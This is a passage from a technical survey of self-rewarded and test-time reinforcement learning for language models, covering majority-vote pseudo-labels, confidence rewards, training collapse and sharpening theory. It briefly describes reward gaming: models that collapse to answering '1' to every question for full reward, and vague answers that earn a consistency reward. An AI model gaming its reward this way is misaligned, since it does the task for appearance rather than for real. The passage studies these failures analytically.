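On GSM8K, ordinary voting on both sets of questions gave almost all of the gain, and letting the phrasings label each other added only 0.2 points. Cross-labeling added 1.0 points on MATH500 and 1.5 on AMC. The method was not entirely self-sufficient, because a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rephrased the questions. It also remained prone to collapse on a second training set. Another version, which takes its pseudo-labels from a slowly updated copy of the policy, was more stable.

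In Bai, Li and colleagues' *TTVS* (2026), the policy rephrases the questions itself. The method skips questions on which fewer than 12.5% or more than 87.5% of the rollouts agree. For the rest, it alternates between voting on each phrasing separately and holding one vote across all of them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 39.5% on three mathematics tests and GPQA before training, 46.0% after TTRL and 48.7% after TTVS. One weakness is that the policy is given the pseudo-label when it rephrases a question, so a wrong label may lead it to write a new question that fits the wrong answer better.

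### Counting meanings instead of exact answers

Exact matching fails when two answers have the same meaning but different wording. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) groups answers by meaning instead. Its method, EMPO, uses text-matching rules for mathematics. For other questions, it uses a small model with 1.5 billion parameters to check whether two final answers are equivalent.

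Each response then receives a reward equal to its group's share of the rollouts, so a large minority still gets some credit. In the first eight-rollout example, the rewards are 0.5 for answering 12, 0.375 for 15 and 0.125 for 9. The mean is about 0.41 and the standard deviation about 0.12, which gives advantages of +0.77, −0.26 and −2.32. The correct rollouts, which answer 15, still have a negative advantage, but it is much smaller than the −1 they get from an all-or-nothing vote. EMPO also skips questions whose answers are almost unanimous or extremely scattered.

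With 20,000 mathematics questions and no labels, EMPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on five tests from 30.7% to 48.1%, slightly above the 46.8% that GRPO reached with the correct answers. The test questions were not part of the training. Results on general knowledge were weaker. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro was as follows:

| Model | Before | Five worked examples in the prompt | EMPO | GRPO, known answers |
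|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.8 | 35.3 | 34.1 | 35.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.1 | 46.8 | 50.1 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.7 | 51.4 | 58.8 | 59.6 |

Putting five worked examples in the prompt helped the 3-billion-parameter model as much as training did. The same method improved the 7-billion-parameter model by nearly 15 points, compared with 18 for EMPO. Much of the headline improvement therefore required only clearer guidance on how to answer, not new knowledge.

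### Looking at the reasoning as well as the answer

CoVo, from Zhang, Yao and colleagues' *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025), also uses the steps leading to an answer as evidence. At each step of a response, it calculates how likely the model is to give each of the candidate answers. The model tended to settle on its final answer early in correct responses and to waver longer in incorrect ones.

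Consistency and volatility describe how the most likely answer changes over the steps of a response. Consistency is the share of steps at which the response's final answer is the most likely candidate. Volatility is the position of the last step at which another candidate was more likely, divided by the total number of steps. For example, suppose a response has five steps, numbered 0 to 4. If another answer is most likely at steps 0 and 1, and the response's final answer is most likely from step 2 on, consistency is 3/5 and volatility is 1/5.

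CoVo groups the responses by final answer and gives each group of $G$ responses the reward

$$r=\frac1G\left\|\sum_{i=1}^{G}\text{Con}_i\,\big[\cos(\text{Vol}_i),\ \sin(\text{Vol}_i)\big]\right\|$$

plus a bonus for exploring less likely steps. Dividing by $G$ means that a larger group does not automatically earn more. Three steady responses that answer 15 could therefore beat four wavering ones that answer 12, which neither TTRL nor EMPO allows. But a model that is sure of a misconception from the first step also produces steady paths.

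Oddly, high volatility lowers the reward only when the responses in a group differ in volatility. If they all have the same volatility, the arrows in the formula's sum all point the same way, and the reward is just the average consistency.

CoVo's advantage over plain voting was small. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 68.2% on MATH500 with CoVo, 67.8% with TTRL, 67.4% with EMPO and 67.4% with GRPO on known answers. On GPQA, it scored 31.7% with CoVo and 31.3% with each of the other three.

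### Tasks without a single answer to count

Voting also causes trouble when a question has several right answers. Asked for a prime number between 20 and 30, a model might answer 23 five times and 29 three times. Both are correct, but majority voting penalizes 29. *MS-TTRL* (2026) studies this setting, where training has to preserve varied answers while still judging which are correct. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) uses a more cautious rule, which rewards an answer only when the consensus is strong and otherwise uses the votes to rule out unlikely answers.

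Majority voting is even harder to apply to essays and research reports, because they contain no short answer to count. EMPO does not solve this, since it compares only short final answers, not the reasoning before them.

One alternative is to check whether responses are compatible. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose training on relations between responses to related prompts, with a model judging whether the relation holds. For example, a supporter and an opponent of a policy might each ask for an assessment of it. The assessments can differ in wording, but they should not reach opposite conclusions to please the person asking. The score is 0 if the responses are consistent and −1 if they are not.

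This widens the range of tasks but makes the reward depend on the judge. The model can also earn reward easily by giving vague answers, which rarely contradict each other. Pres and colleagues therefore recommend combining consistency with a reward for helpful and specific answers, or limiting how far the model can move from its starting point.

Agreement is harder to measure when agents take many actions. Two agents can book the same flight after searching in a different order, so comparing their actions one by one would miss their agreement. A vote could compare the end results, such as the bookings in a database. Every action in a run that matched the majority result would then get the same credit, including the useless ones.

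Another option is to vote on each action separately, sampling several next actions from the same situation and rewarding the most common. This gives more specific feedback, but the most common action may only be a habit, and several actions may be equally good. Zuo and colleagues leave agentic tasks to future work, so their gains on mathematics are no evidence for either approach. Voting on end results would also require a copy of the environment that the trainer can reset, since an agent can't book 64 real flights for a single vote. With such a copy, the trainer can also check whether a booking succeeded, which is better evidence than a vote.

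## How training on the majority locks in wrong answers

Early in training on majority votes, agreement among the model's answers and accuracy usually rise together. In longer runs, agreement can keep rising after accuracy has peaked, and the model can lose nearly all the accuracy it gained.

### Self-Rewarded Training and its collapse

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar et al., 2025) tested how long the gains from voting last. Its method, Self-Rewarded Training, uses the same reward as TTRL but applies it mainly to large training sets instead of the test questions. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered each of 16 problems 32 times, and RLOO updated its weights.

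The experiments used three separate training sets: 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 older AIME problems, and DAPO, a collection of 17,398 mostly competition problems. The tests were AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. With the MATH and AIME training sets, training on majority-vote answers did about as well as training on known answers, and its best accuracy was roughly double that of the untrained model. On DAPO, it initially kept pace with training on known answers. Its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level the known-answer run finally reached, and then fell while the known-answer run kept improving. Majority-vote training on MATH for more than two passes also ended in collapse.

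By step 1,200 on DAPO, the model answered 1 to every question, and a few incoherent tokens had replaced its reasoning. When asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, it wrote "espionage" and then answered 1, though the correct answer is eight. The voting reward and the policy's divergence from the original model both jumped just as accuracy collapsed.

A model that answers 1 whatever the question gets full reward, because the majority answer is then always 1 and every rollout matches it. The model is also unlikely to recover, because a unanimous group has no differences in reward to learn from. Only the KL penalty still pulls the model back toward its starting point, and its coefficient here was just 0.001.

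The model ended up giving the same answer to every question. This is worse than only becoming certain of its original majority answers, which would have left it about as accurate as its first vote.

### Stopping early, fixing the labels and choosing easier problems

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. The simplest was to stop training when accuracy peaked, though this requires some known answers. They found the peak by checking accuracy on a labelled 1% of DAPO, or about 174 problems. This small sample was enough because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all the test sets.

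Another approach was to take the majority vote once, with the untrained model, and keep those pseudo-labels throughout training. Answering 1 to everything then earns a reward only on questions whose stored label is 1. Training was much more stable and reached similar accuracy to Self-Rewarded Training. Voting again after every update therefore added little accuracy in this experiment, although training with fixed labels could never correct the wrong ones.

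Shafayat and colleagues also trained on only the easiest third of DAPO. They chose these problems either by how often the untrained model was right, which requires labels, or by the size of its majority, which doesn't. Neither version collapsed during three passes, and both reached about the same accuracy as training with labels on the full set. But three passes through a third of the problems is only as much training as one pass through all of them. The voting reward also quickly rose to about 0.9, leaving the model little to learn from, and they acknowledge that the model might still collapse with more training. A run on a random third would have separated the effect of easier problems from the effect of fewer problems.

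The results were similar for Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger model. It was stable on MATH, had mixed results on the AIME problems and collapsed on DAPO, but not on the easier third.

### Tuning delays the collapse

He and colleagues used the same DAPO problems to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with eight rollouts per problem. Early in training, voting matched or beat labelled training on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. The voting reward then kept rising while test accuracy and the share of correct rewards fell. The policy's entropy also dropped faster than it did in labelled training.

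They varied four settings to find out whether a poor choice had caused the decline:

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Rollouts per problem | With 32, collapse within 180 steps; with 16, within 220; with 8 or fewer, none in one pass |
| Problems per weight update | With 1, collapse within 20 steps; with all 64 in the batch, the most stable training |
| KL penalty of 0.005 | Collapse about 40 steps later, with more erratic training |
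| Sampling temperature (higher means more varied responses) | At 0.6 or 0.8, unstable pseudo-labels; at 1.2, longer stability but a lower peak; 1.0 was the best compromise |

Updating after every problem does so much damage because the rewards go out of date. The model collects rollouts for 64 problems, then updates its weights 64 times before collecting more. The later updates therefore use responses and votes from an older version of the policy.

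Combining the most stable settings delayed the collapse to around step 1,000, after about four passes through the data. He and colleagues conclude that the decline may be a fundamental limit rather than an engineering problem. Their experiment supports this for a model that keeps voting on its own labels. But the settings they tuned did not include fixed pseudo-labels or easier problems, so the result does not show that those remedies would fail.

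Stability varied widely between models. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of correct rewards fell nearly to zero by step 200, while a model of the same size with extra training on long reasoning stayed above 80% throughout. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40. Larger models were not more stable. Qwen3-1.7B-Base lasted longer than Qwen3-4B-Base, and a 3-billion-parameter mathematics model based on Llama outlasted the 8-billion-parameter version by about 40 steps.

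### Which problems get better and which get worse

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems through TTRL. They compared each problem's accuracy at the start, averaged over the first three checkpoints, with its accuracy at the end, averaged over the last five. A checkpoint is a saved version of the model. These were the main categories:

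| Category | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | At least 70% | At least 60% |
| Learned | Below 15% | At least 50% |
| Degraded | At least 50% | More than 20 points lower |
| Always wrong | Below 15% | Below 50% |

Two more categories cover problems that started between these levels. Across three models on MATH500 and AIME 2025, 44.5% of problems were stable, 0.7% were learned and 21.6% degraded, so about 31 problems degraded for every one learned.

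The totals conceal very different results for the three models. On MATH500, the percentages were:

| Model | Stable | Learned | Degraded | Average accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2.8 | 0.2 | 53.8 | 43.9 → 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.0 | 0.6 | 13.8 | 77.2 → 81.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 52.9 → 89.1 |

The Llama run on MATH500 accounts for 269 of the roughly 343 degraded cases. Qwen3-4B had almost none, because its majority answers were mostly right from the start. The damage was also small on very hard tests, where a model has few correct answers to lose. On AIME 2024, Llama got 76.7% of the 30 problems wrong throughout, and only one problem degraded.

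An average can hide losses like these if other problems improve. Suppose that, out of 100 problems, 60 rise from 80% to 95% accuracy, 15 fall from 70% to 10%, and the rest stay the same. The average does not change, even though the model now rarely solves 15 problems that it usually got right before. Lin and colleagues argue that the gains from TTRL hide damage in this way.

But their figures are inconsistent. Llama's accuracy fell by an average of 63 points on the problems that degraded, which made up 53.8% of the total. That alone should have lowered its overall accuracy by about 34 points. Hardly any other problems improved, yet the reported average rose by 8 points. Qwen2.5-7B has the same discrepancy, since its degraded problems should have lowered its average by about 8 points, but the average rose by 4. The two sets of figures may come from different checkpoints. The results are therefore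 better evidence that TTRL can lower a model's accuracy on problems it could already solve than that the average hides this loss.

The 0.7% figure also probably understates what the models learned. The starting accuracy includes checkpoints from after training began, so a very early gain counts as something the model could already do. A problem whose accuracy rises from 20% to 90% does not count as learned either, because it started above 15%. This matters most for Qwen3-4B, whose average rose by 36 points although only 0.4% of the problems counted as learned.

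### How an early lead becomes permanent

On the MATH500 problems where Llama's performance degraded or was always wrong, the correct answer won the vote about 58% of the time early in training. By the final third, it almost never won. Lin and colleagues call the period in which the correct answer can still win the "extinction window".

A simple example shows why the window closes. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a correct answer and one particular wrong answer, and never gives any other. Each update multiplies the odds of the winning answer by 1.5, which is a much larger change than a real update would make. If the wrong answer wins the first three votes, the chances are as follows:

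| Votes lost by the correct answer | Chance that one rollout is correct | Chance of winning the next vote among 5 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 40% | 32% |
| 2 | 31% | 17% |
| 3 | 23% | 8% |

Each time the correct answer loses the vote, training makes the model less likely to produce it, so it is more likely to lose the next vote too. The first few votes can therefore determine which answer the model ends up giving, even if it initially produced the competing answers equally often.

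With 65 rollouts instead of five, the chance of winning the next vote drops to about 5% after a single loss. Larger votes make pseudo-labels steadier, as Wang and colleagues found, but they also make an early mistake harder to reverse. This may partly explain why training with 32 rollouts collapsed sooner in the experiments by He and colleagues. Their own explanation is that a larger group strengthens the push toward the majority.

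For Llama on MATH500, the correct answer appeared in 41.1% of responses while the majority answer was still changing, and in 3.3% after it had settled. When the model got worse at a problem, it rarely recovered. Majority answers kept changing for about the first third of training on MATH500 and settled sooner on AIME.

### The flip rate as a warning sign

Without labels, a trainer can still check whether the majority answer keeps changing, though not whether the correct answer is losing. Lin and colleagues measure this with the flip rate, the fraction of the last five steps in which a problem's pseudo-label (its majority answer) changed. If the pseudo-labels are 15, 12, 15, 12, 12 and 12, the label changed in three of the five steps, so the flip rate is 0.6. If it stays at 12 for the next three steps, the flip rate falls to zero.

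When Llama trained on AMC, the flip rate rose sharply at first, while the correct answer was still winning the vote on more than 31% of problems. The flip rate then dropped, and test accuracy fell afterwards. A falling flip rate can therefore be a sign that little time remains to change the outcome, but it doesn't show whether the majority has settled on a right or wrong answer, because the rate falls to zero either way.

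### TTRL-Guard

TTRL-Guard uses the flip rate to decide how much to train on each problem. It has three parts:

1. **Smaller updates while the vote is unsettled.** The method multiplies the problem's contribution to the update by 1 minus half the flip rate. At a flip rate of 0.6, the weight is 0.7. It is lower still if the current majority is large despite the recent changes, or if one answer has dominated from the beginning.
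2. **Some reward for large minorities.** If the flip rate is above 0.3, any losing answer with at least a quarter of the rollouts also earns a small reward. This can keep a correct minority alive, but it rewards a wrong minority of the same size too.
3. **Fewer updates after the vote has settled.** If a problem's majority answer used to change often but now averages more than half the votes, the method skips the problem 70% of the time. It still samples responses, and the occasional update leaves some chance of recovery.

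The weight in the first part returns to 1 as the flip rate on a previously contested problem falls to zero, so this part alone can slow the move toward a wrong answer but can't stop training on that answer afterwards. Skipping settled problems limits the damage from this later training, but the method also skips problems that have settled on the right answer.

The table shows average accuracy in percent over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH500. SCOPE is another method for improving TTRL, which weights votes by the model's confidence at each step:

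| Model | Before | TTRL | SCOPE | TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.3 | 24.1 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.3 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3 | 57.6 | 59.5 | 59.7 |

TTRL-Guard beat plain TTRL on all three averages. About two thirds of its 3.2-point lead on Qwen2.5-7B came from AIME 2025, where it scored 24.1% and TTRL scored 15.6%. That is a relative gain of 54% but only two or three more correct answers. Its average lead on the other three tests was 1.4 points.

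The effect on individual problems was larger. On MATH500, TTRL-Guard reduced the share of degraded problems from 53.8% to 24.0% for Llama and from 13.8% to 3.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. The share of learned problems rose only from 0.2% to 0.8% for Llama and from 0.6% to 1.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, so the method mainly preserves what the model can already do. These figures come from the same per-problem analysis that conflicts with the reported averages, so their exact size is uncertain.

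Each part improved the averages even when used alone. Skipping problems also saves computation. The complete method cut the time per training step by 29.3% on Qwen2.5-7B, but on Llama, where skipping saved less, each step took 3.8% longer.

Lin and colleagues say that TTRL-Guard works best when initial accuracy is between about 30% and 70%. Below that range, there may be no correct minority to protect, and above it, few problems are at risk. The settings may also need adjusting for each dataset, and choosing them by accuracy would require labels, which the method itself doesn't need.

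The flip rate changes before accuracy does, which Lin and colleagues treat as evidence that controlling the flips causes the improvement. The order alone does not establish that, because TTRL-Guard also changes the rewards and skips updates.

### When the model also writes the problems

A model can train without existing problems by writing its own, and some methods then use a majority vote to find the answers. The model therefore also decides which problems to vote on, and the problems most useful for training tend to have the least reliable votes.

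Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one base model, a Challenger that writes mathematics problems and a Solver that answers them. Each round goes as follows:

1. The Challenger writes problems, and the Solver answers each one ten times.
2. GRPO rewards the Challenger for problems that divide the Solver's answers, with a penalty for problems that resemble one another.
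3. The trained Challenger writes 8,000 new problems, and the Solver again answers each one ten times.
4. The method keeps the problems on which three to seven of the ten answers match the majority.
5. The Solver trains on these problems, with its majority answers as the pseudo-labels.

If a share $\hat p$ of the Solver's answers match the majority, the Challenger's reward before the penalty is

$$1-2\left|\hat p-\tfrac12\right|$$

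The Challenger receives a reward of 1 for a problem on which five of the ten answers agree, and 0.2 for one on which nine agree. It therefore learns to write problems that are hard for the current Solver, but an evenly divided vote is also more likely to produce a wrong label. Discarding problems with fewer than three matching answers removes some of the worst cases, including questions too unclear to answer.

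To see how the labels changed, Huang, Yu and colleagues sampled 200 problems from each of the first three rounds with Qwen3-4B-Base and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. They also tested the Solver from round 1 on all three sets, which shows how much harder the problems became for a fixed model:

| Problems from | Accuracy of the round 1 Solver | Accuracy of the pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 59.0% | 79.0% |
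| Round 2 | 53.0% | 69.0% |
| Round 3 | 47.0% | 63.0% |

By round 3, more than a third of the labels were wrong by this standard. GPT-4o may also make more mistakes on harder problems, so some of the apparent decline could come from its errors. Huang acknowledged in a VentureBeat interview that falling label quality is a fundamental problem for self-evolving models.

The Solver's average score on mathematics tests rose at first and later fell:

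| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 16.77 | 27.39 | 27.15 | 25.05 | 25.15 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.71 | 39.19 | 39.20 | 37.03 | 38.27 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.58 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 | 46.52 |

These declines are much milder than the collapse on DAPO, and every model finished well above its starting score. Falling label accuracy does not fully explain the declines, because the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving through round 3 while its pseudo-labels were getting worse. Evidently, a model can learn for a while from a set with many wrong labels.

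In R-Zero, the larger models peaked later, the opposite of what He and colleagues found on DAPO. This may be because R-Zero adjusts the problems to each Solver's level, while every model on DAPO faced the same problems. The R-Zero runs also lasted only 60 steps, so they may not show how the models would compare in a longer run.

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps the R-Zero loop but gives the Challenger some human-written problems as examples and includes human problems in the pool from which it selects training problems of medium difficulty. *Absolute Zero* (2025) avoids voting by having the model write programming tasks, so that software can check the answers. After short training runs with Qwen3-4B-Base, however, Huang, Yu and colleagues measured a lower mathematics average for Absolute Zero (46.4%) than for R-Zero (49.9%). Absolute Zero had trained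 on code, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels.

Self-written problems keep helping for more rounds in some systems than in others. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains search agents on questions they write themselves, performance improved little or not at all after the second round. In *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models that work with images and text, average accuracy was still rising in round five.

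Pseudo-labels can become more accurate even as the problems get harder. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) selects unlabelled problems in each of three rounds, and label accuracy rose from round to round although the selected problems became more difficult. This method draws on an existing set of problems, whereas R-Zero trains a Challenger to produce problems on which the model's answers disagree.

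## Why these rewards amplify what the model already prefers

In majority-vote training, an answer that wins the early votes usually keeps winning. A few lines of algebra explain why for a single problem, and part of the argument also applies to confidence rewards. Explaining why a model trained on thousands of problems can end up giving the same answer to all of them requires a theory of how the problems affect one another, which this argument does not provide.

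### One update on one problem

Under a KL penalty, the best policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled. With majority voting, $r$ is 1 for every response that ends in the majority answer and 0 for the rest. He and colleagues take the current policy as the reference and calculate the result of a full update, meaning one that reaches the optimum. If $p$ is the majority answer's share of the probability before the update and $p'$ its share afterwards, then

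$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each full update therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. Suppose $\beta$ is 1, so the factor is about 2.72, and the majority answer starts with a share of 0.40. Its odds are 0.40/0.60 = 0.67. One update raises them to 1.81, which is a share of 1.81/2.81 = 0.64. If the majority answer is wrong and the correct answer starts at 0.30, the shares change as follows:

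| Full updates | Majority answer (wrong) | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

The calculation is the same whichever answer is correct, because correctness does not enter the formula.

The shares keep rising only because the reference moves with the policy. Most training recipes with a KL penalty measure the distance from the model before training. With a fixed reference and $\beta$ = 1, the optimal share would stay at 0.64 no matter how long training lasted. In practice the difference is small, because typical penalties are so weak that even the fixed-reference optimum gives the majority answer nearly all the probability. He and colleagues used no KL penalty by default in their experiments, so the formula describes the direction of training better than its speed.

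### The convergence theorem

He et al. prove that if this process repeats, the majority answer's share converges to 1, so the model would end up exactly as accurate as its first majority vote. The responses that lead to that answer keep their original proportions, while the share of all other responses shrinks geometrically, by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ per update.

The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that its share rises at every update. A steady rise is not enough, however. A share that goes from 0.40 to 0.45, 0.475 and 0.4875, halving its distance from 0.50 each time, rises forever without passing 0.50. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger assumption, which is that every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum. The share then does converge to 1, but more slowly. If each update covers a fraction $\eta$ of the distance, the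 remaining share eventually shrinks at each update by a factor of

$$1-\eta\,\big(1-e^{-1/\beta}\big)$$

With $\beta$ = 1, this factor is 0.37 for full updates but 0.94 if each update covers a tenth of the distance, in which case halving the remaining share takes about 11 updates. The stated rate of $e^{-1/\beta}$ is correct only for full updates in the long run. In the example above, the remaining share is multiplied by 0.59, then 0.47, then 0.41, as the factor approaches 0.37. When $\beta$ is very small, $e^{-1/\beta}$ is practically zero, so the speed depends almost entirely on $\eta$.

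To test the assumption that the majority answer stays the same, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of four MATH500 problems, with 1,024 rollouts per update. The leading answers started with shares of 7% to 15%, rose at each of the first ten steps, and reached 98.5% to 99.8% by step 50, and no other answer ever took the lead. But their ordinary runs used eight rollouts, and an answer with a 7% share is missing from more than half of all groups of eight, so another answer would often win the early votes. The assumption is more realistic when each vote uses very many rollouts, or once one answer is well ahead. In the TTRL runs that Lin and colleagues followed, majority answers on MATH500 kept changing for about the first third of training.

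### Extending the argument to confidence

The same optimum shows what happens when the reward is a response's log-probability under the current policy. The factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ becomes $\pi(y|x)^{1/\beta}$, so the new policy is

$$\pi'(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi(y|x)^{1+1/\beta}$$

With $\beta$ = 1, each full update squares the ratio of any two responses' probabilities. A response that was four times as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely after one update and 256 times as likely after two.

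He and colleagues sketch a proof for a wider group of rewards, assuming that a more probable response always earns a higher reward. An update then increases the leading response's advantage, and that response still earns a higher reward at the next update. Sequence probability meets this condition. They also include the two entropy rewards, but averaging over the length of a response can break the condition. In the earlier comparison of a 10-token guess with a 100-token solution, the guess was more likely, but the solution has the higher average log-probability (−0.11 compared with −0.51). Trajectory-level entropy therefore favours the solution, even though it is less likely.

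Self-certainty also fails the condition, as He and colleagues acknowledge, because an improbable response can pass through very concentrated token distributions. They argue that self-certainty still pushes the policy toward more concentrated predictions. For the averaged rewards, the theory supports a drift toward certainty but does not establish that the policy will settle on the response that was most likely at first. A response's length and repetitiveness can also affect the outcome, which is how some confidence rewards lead to padding or very short answers.

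### Where the improvement can come from

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) developed a theory of sharpening in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, before TTRL and Intuitor appeared. They wanted to explain how self-training can help even though it cannot add information that the model lacks. They proposed that a model may contain useful knowledge that rarely appears in ordinary samples. Calculating the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable response is computationally intractable in the worst case.

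Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, can miss the most likely full response. Suppose a model starts with token A 60% of the time and then chooses equally among three continuations, so each of those responses has a probability of 20%. The other 40% of the time, it starts with token B and always continues the same way, so that response has a probability of 40%. Greedy decoding starts with A and misses the response that starts with B. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding is guaranteed to find the most likely response only if that response has a probability above 50%. Sharpening does the search during training, so that a single sample from the trained model finds a response that previously took many samples to find.

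In their main analysis, the reward is the log-probability under the *base* model, which stays fixed. The optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}^{1+1/\beta}$, the same power law as above, but the scorer does not change as training continues. The cost depends on how often the base model already produces its most likely response $y^*$. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient:

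$$C_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x)\,|\,x)}\right]$$

If the model gives that response a probability of 0.001 on every prompt, the coefficient is 1,000. In the worst case, the number of samples needed provably grows roughly in proportion to the coefficient. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores new responses can need fewer samples, but only if the set of possible models has additional structure.

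Likelihood and voting can favour different answers. Suppose 50 different derivations lead to the answer 15, each with a probability of 1%, and one derivation leads to 12 with a probability of 10%. Voting favours 15 because its derivations add up to 50%, while likelihood sharpening favours 12 because its derivation is the most likely single one. This may help explain why Kang and colleagues found that, on problems with clear final answers, the most common answer was more accurate than the one the model was most confident in.

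Neither theory guarantees that the favoured answer is correct, but Huang and colleagues found some evidence that likelihood is a useful guide to correctness. For many pairings of seven models and six tasks, choosing the most likely of 50 responses was more accurate than greedy decoding.

### Training on one problem at a time

He et al. trained a model separately on each of 25 MATH500 problems, the setup that most closely matches the theory's setting. As the theory predicts, training on confidence usually only made the model more certain of its top answer, and it changed whether that answer was right on only three problems.

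The exceptions show which preference training amplifies, because the highest-reward rollouts predicted the outcome better than the initial top answer did. On the two problems that went from wrong to right, the highest-reward rollout in each group was usually right. On the one that went from right to wrong, it alternated between right and wrong.

Training on one problem can also change the answer to another. He and colleagues trained the model, one problem at a time, on six problems whose highest-reward rollouts were mostly wrong. They then tested it on two problems it had not trained on, and its answers to both went from wrong to right. But training directly on those two problems had also corrected the answers, so He and colleagues already knew that sharpening could fix them. The experiment shows that this transfer can happen, but not how common it is.

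Other results also go beyond what a single-problem theory can explain. The theorem predicts no improvement on the initial vote, but TTRL took Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 50.8% with a vote over 1,024 responses to 68.1% with single ones. (He and colleagues attribute these figures to AIME 2024, but they match the AMC results that Zuo and colleagues reported.)

Interaction between problems can also greatly reduce accuracy. In another experiment, He and colleagues had the model answer 1,024 problems eight times each, then made 1,024 updates using the rewards from those first votes. The voting reward reached 1, as the theory predicts, but accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC fell to zero. The theorem doesn't explain this drop because it describes only the problem the model is training on.

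### Why a larger training set can be more dangerous

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority voting on random subsets of DAPO, the collection of competition problems used in the long collapse runs. Every run had 600 updates with 32 problems in each, so the model saw the problems in the small sets far more often:

| Problems | Average passes through the set | Result |
|---|---|---|
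| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 38 | Collapse |
| 2,048 | 9 | Collapse |
| 8,192 | 2.3 | Collapse |
| 16,384 | 1.2 | Collapse |

The three smallest settings were each run with three random seeds. The runs with 32 problems never collapsed, and those with 512 always did. Repetition therefore can't be the main cause of collapse, since the runs that repeated problems most were the least likely to collapse. A run on the 40 problems of AMC was also stable and improved accuracy on both AMC and AIME 2024. This stability may be why TTRL works as well as it does on small test sets.

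A further run used 32 problems chosen because the base model's majority answer was wrong. Each of these wrong answers appeared in more than 40% of 64 responses. During training, the majority vote matched the correct answer on one or two problems at a few early steps, and on none after step 100. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC nevertheless improved, and the model did not collapse. The improvement can't have come from learning the correct answers to the training problems, since the rewards almost never favoured them.

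He and colleagues suggest that a small set leads the model to memorize answers without changing its general behaviour. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the policy's KL divergence from the original model was only 0.057, and with 512 problems it was about twice as large. This fits their explanation but does not establish it, because a collapsing model would move further from the original whatever the cause. The boundary between 128 and 512 problems was also observed with only one model and one collection of problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained stably on the 12,000 problems of MATH for about two passes in Shafayat and colleagues' experiments.

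### A common push toward one answer

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the effect of dataset size by the parameters that problems share. Some parameters affect many answers in the same way, for example by making the answer "1" more likely whatever the question. In outline, the process works like this:

1. Each problem sharpens toward its own favoured answer. With $N$ problems in the training set, each receives about $1/N$ of the updates, so a larger set slows this down.
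2. Every problem also changes the shared parameters. While different problems favour different answers, their pushes on these parameters nearly cancel.
3. Random sampling leaves a slight tilt toward one answer. As long as most problems are undecided, the tilt grows.
4. If the problems become confident soon enough, the tilt dies away and each keeps its own answer. If there are too many problems, the tilt has time to pull all of them to the same answer.

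Step 3 follows from how the strength of the push depends on confidence. Ding's basic model has two possible answers, + and −, and three votes per update. If a problem gives its favoured answer with probability $p$, the average push toward that answer is

$$F=p\,(1-p)\,(2p-1)$$

Suppose half the problems favour + and half favour −, all with $p$ = 0.60, so their pushes cancel. A small tilt toward + then raises the first group's confidence to 0.65 and lowers the second group's to 0.55. The first group now pushes toward + with a strength of 0.068, and the second pushes toward − with only 0.025, so the tilt grows. If the problems start at 0.90 instead, a similar tilt moves the groups to about 0.92 and 0.88. Their pushes are then 0.062 and 0.080, so the tilt shrinks. A small tilt grows when the starting confidence is below about 79%, where $F$ reaches its maximum, and shrinks when it is above.

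The outcome depends on whether the tilt grows enough before the problems pass that point. The critical number of problems is approximately

$$N_c\simeq\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln\!\big[F^\star/F(a)\big]}$$

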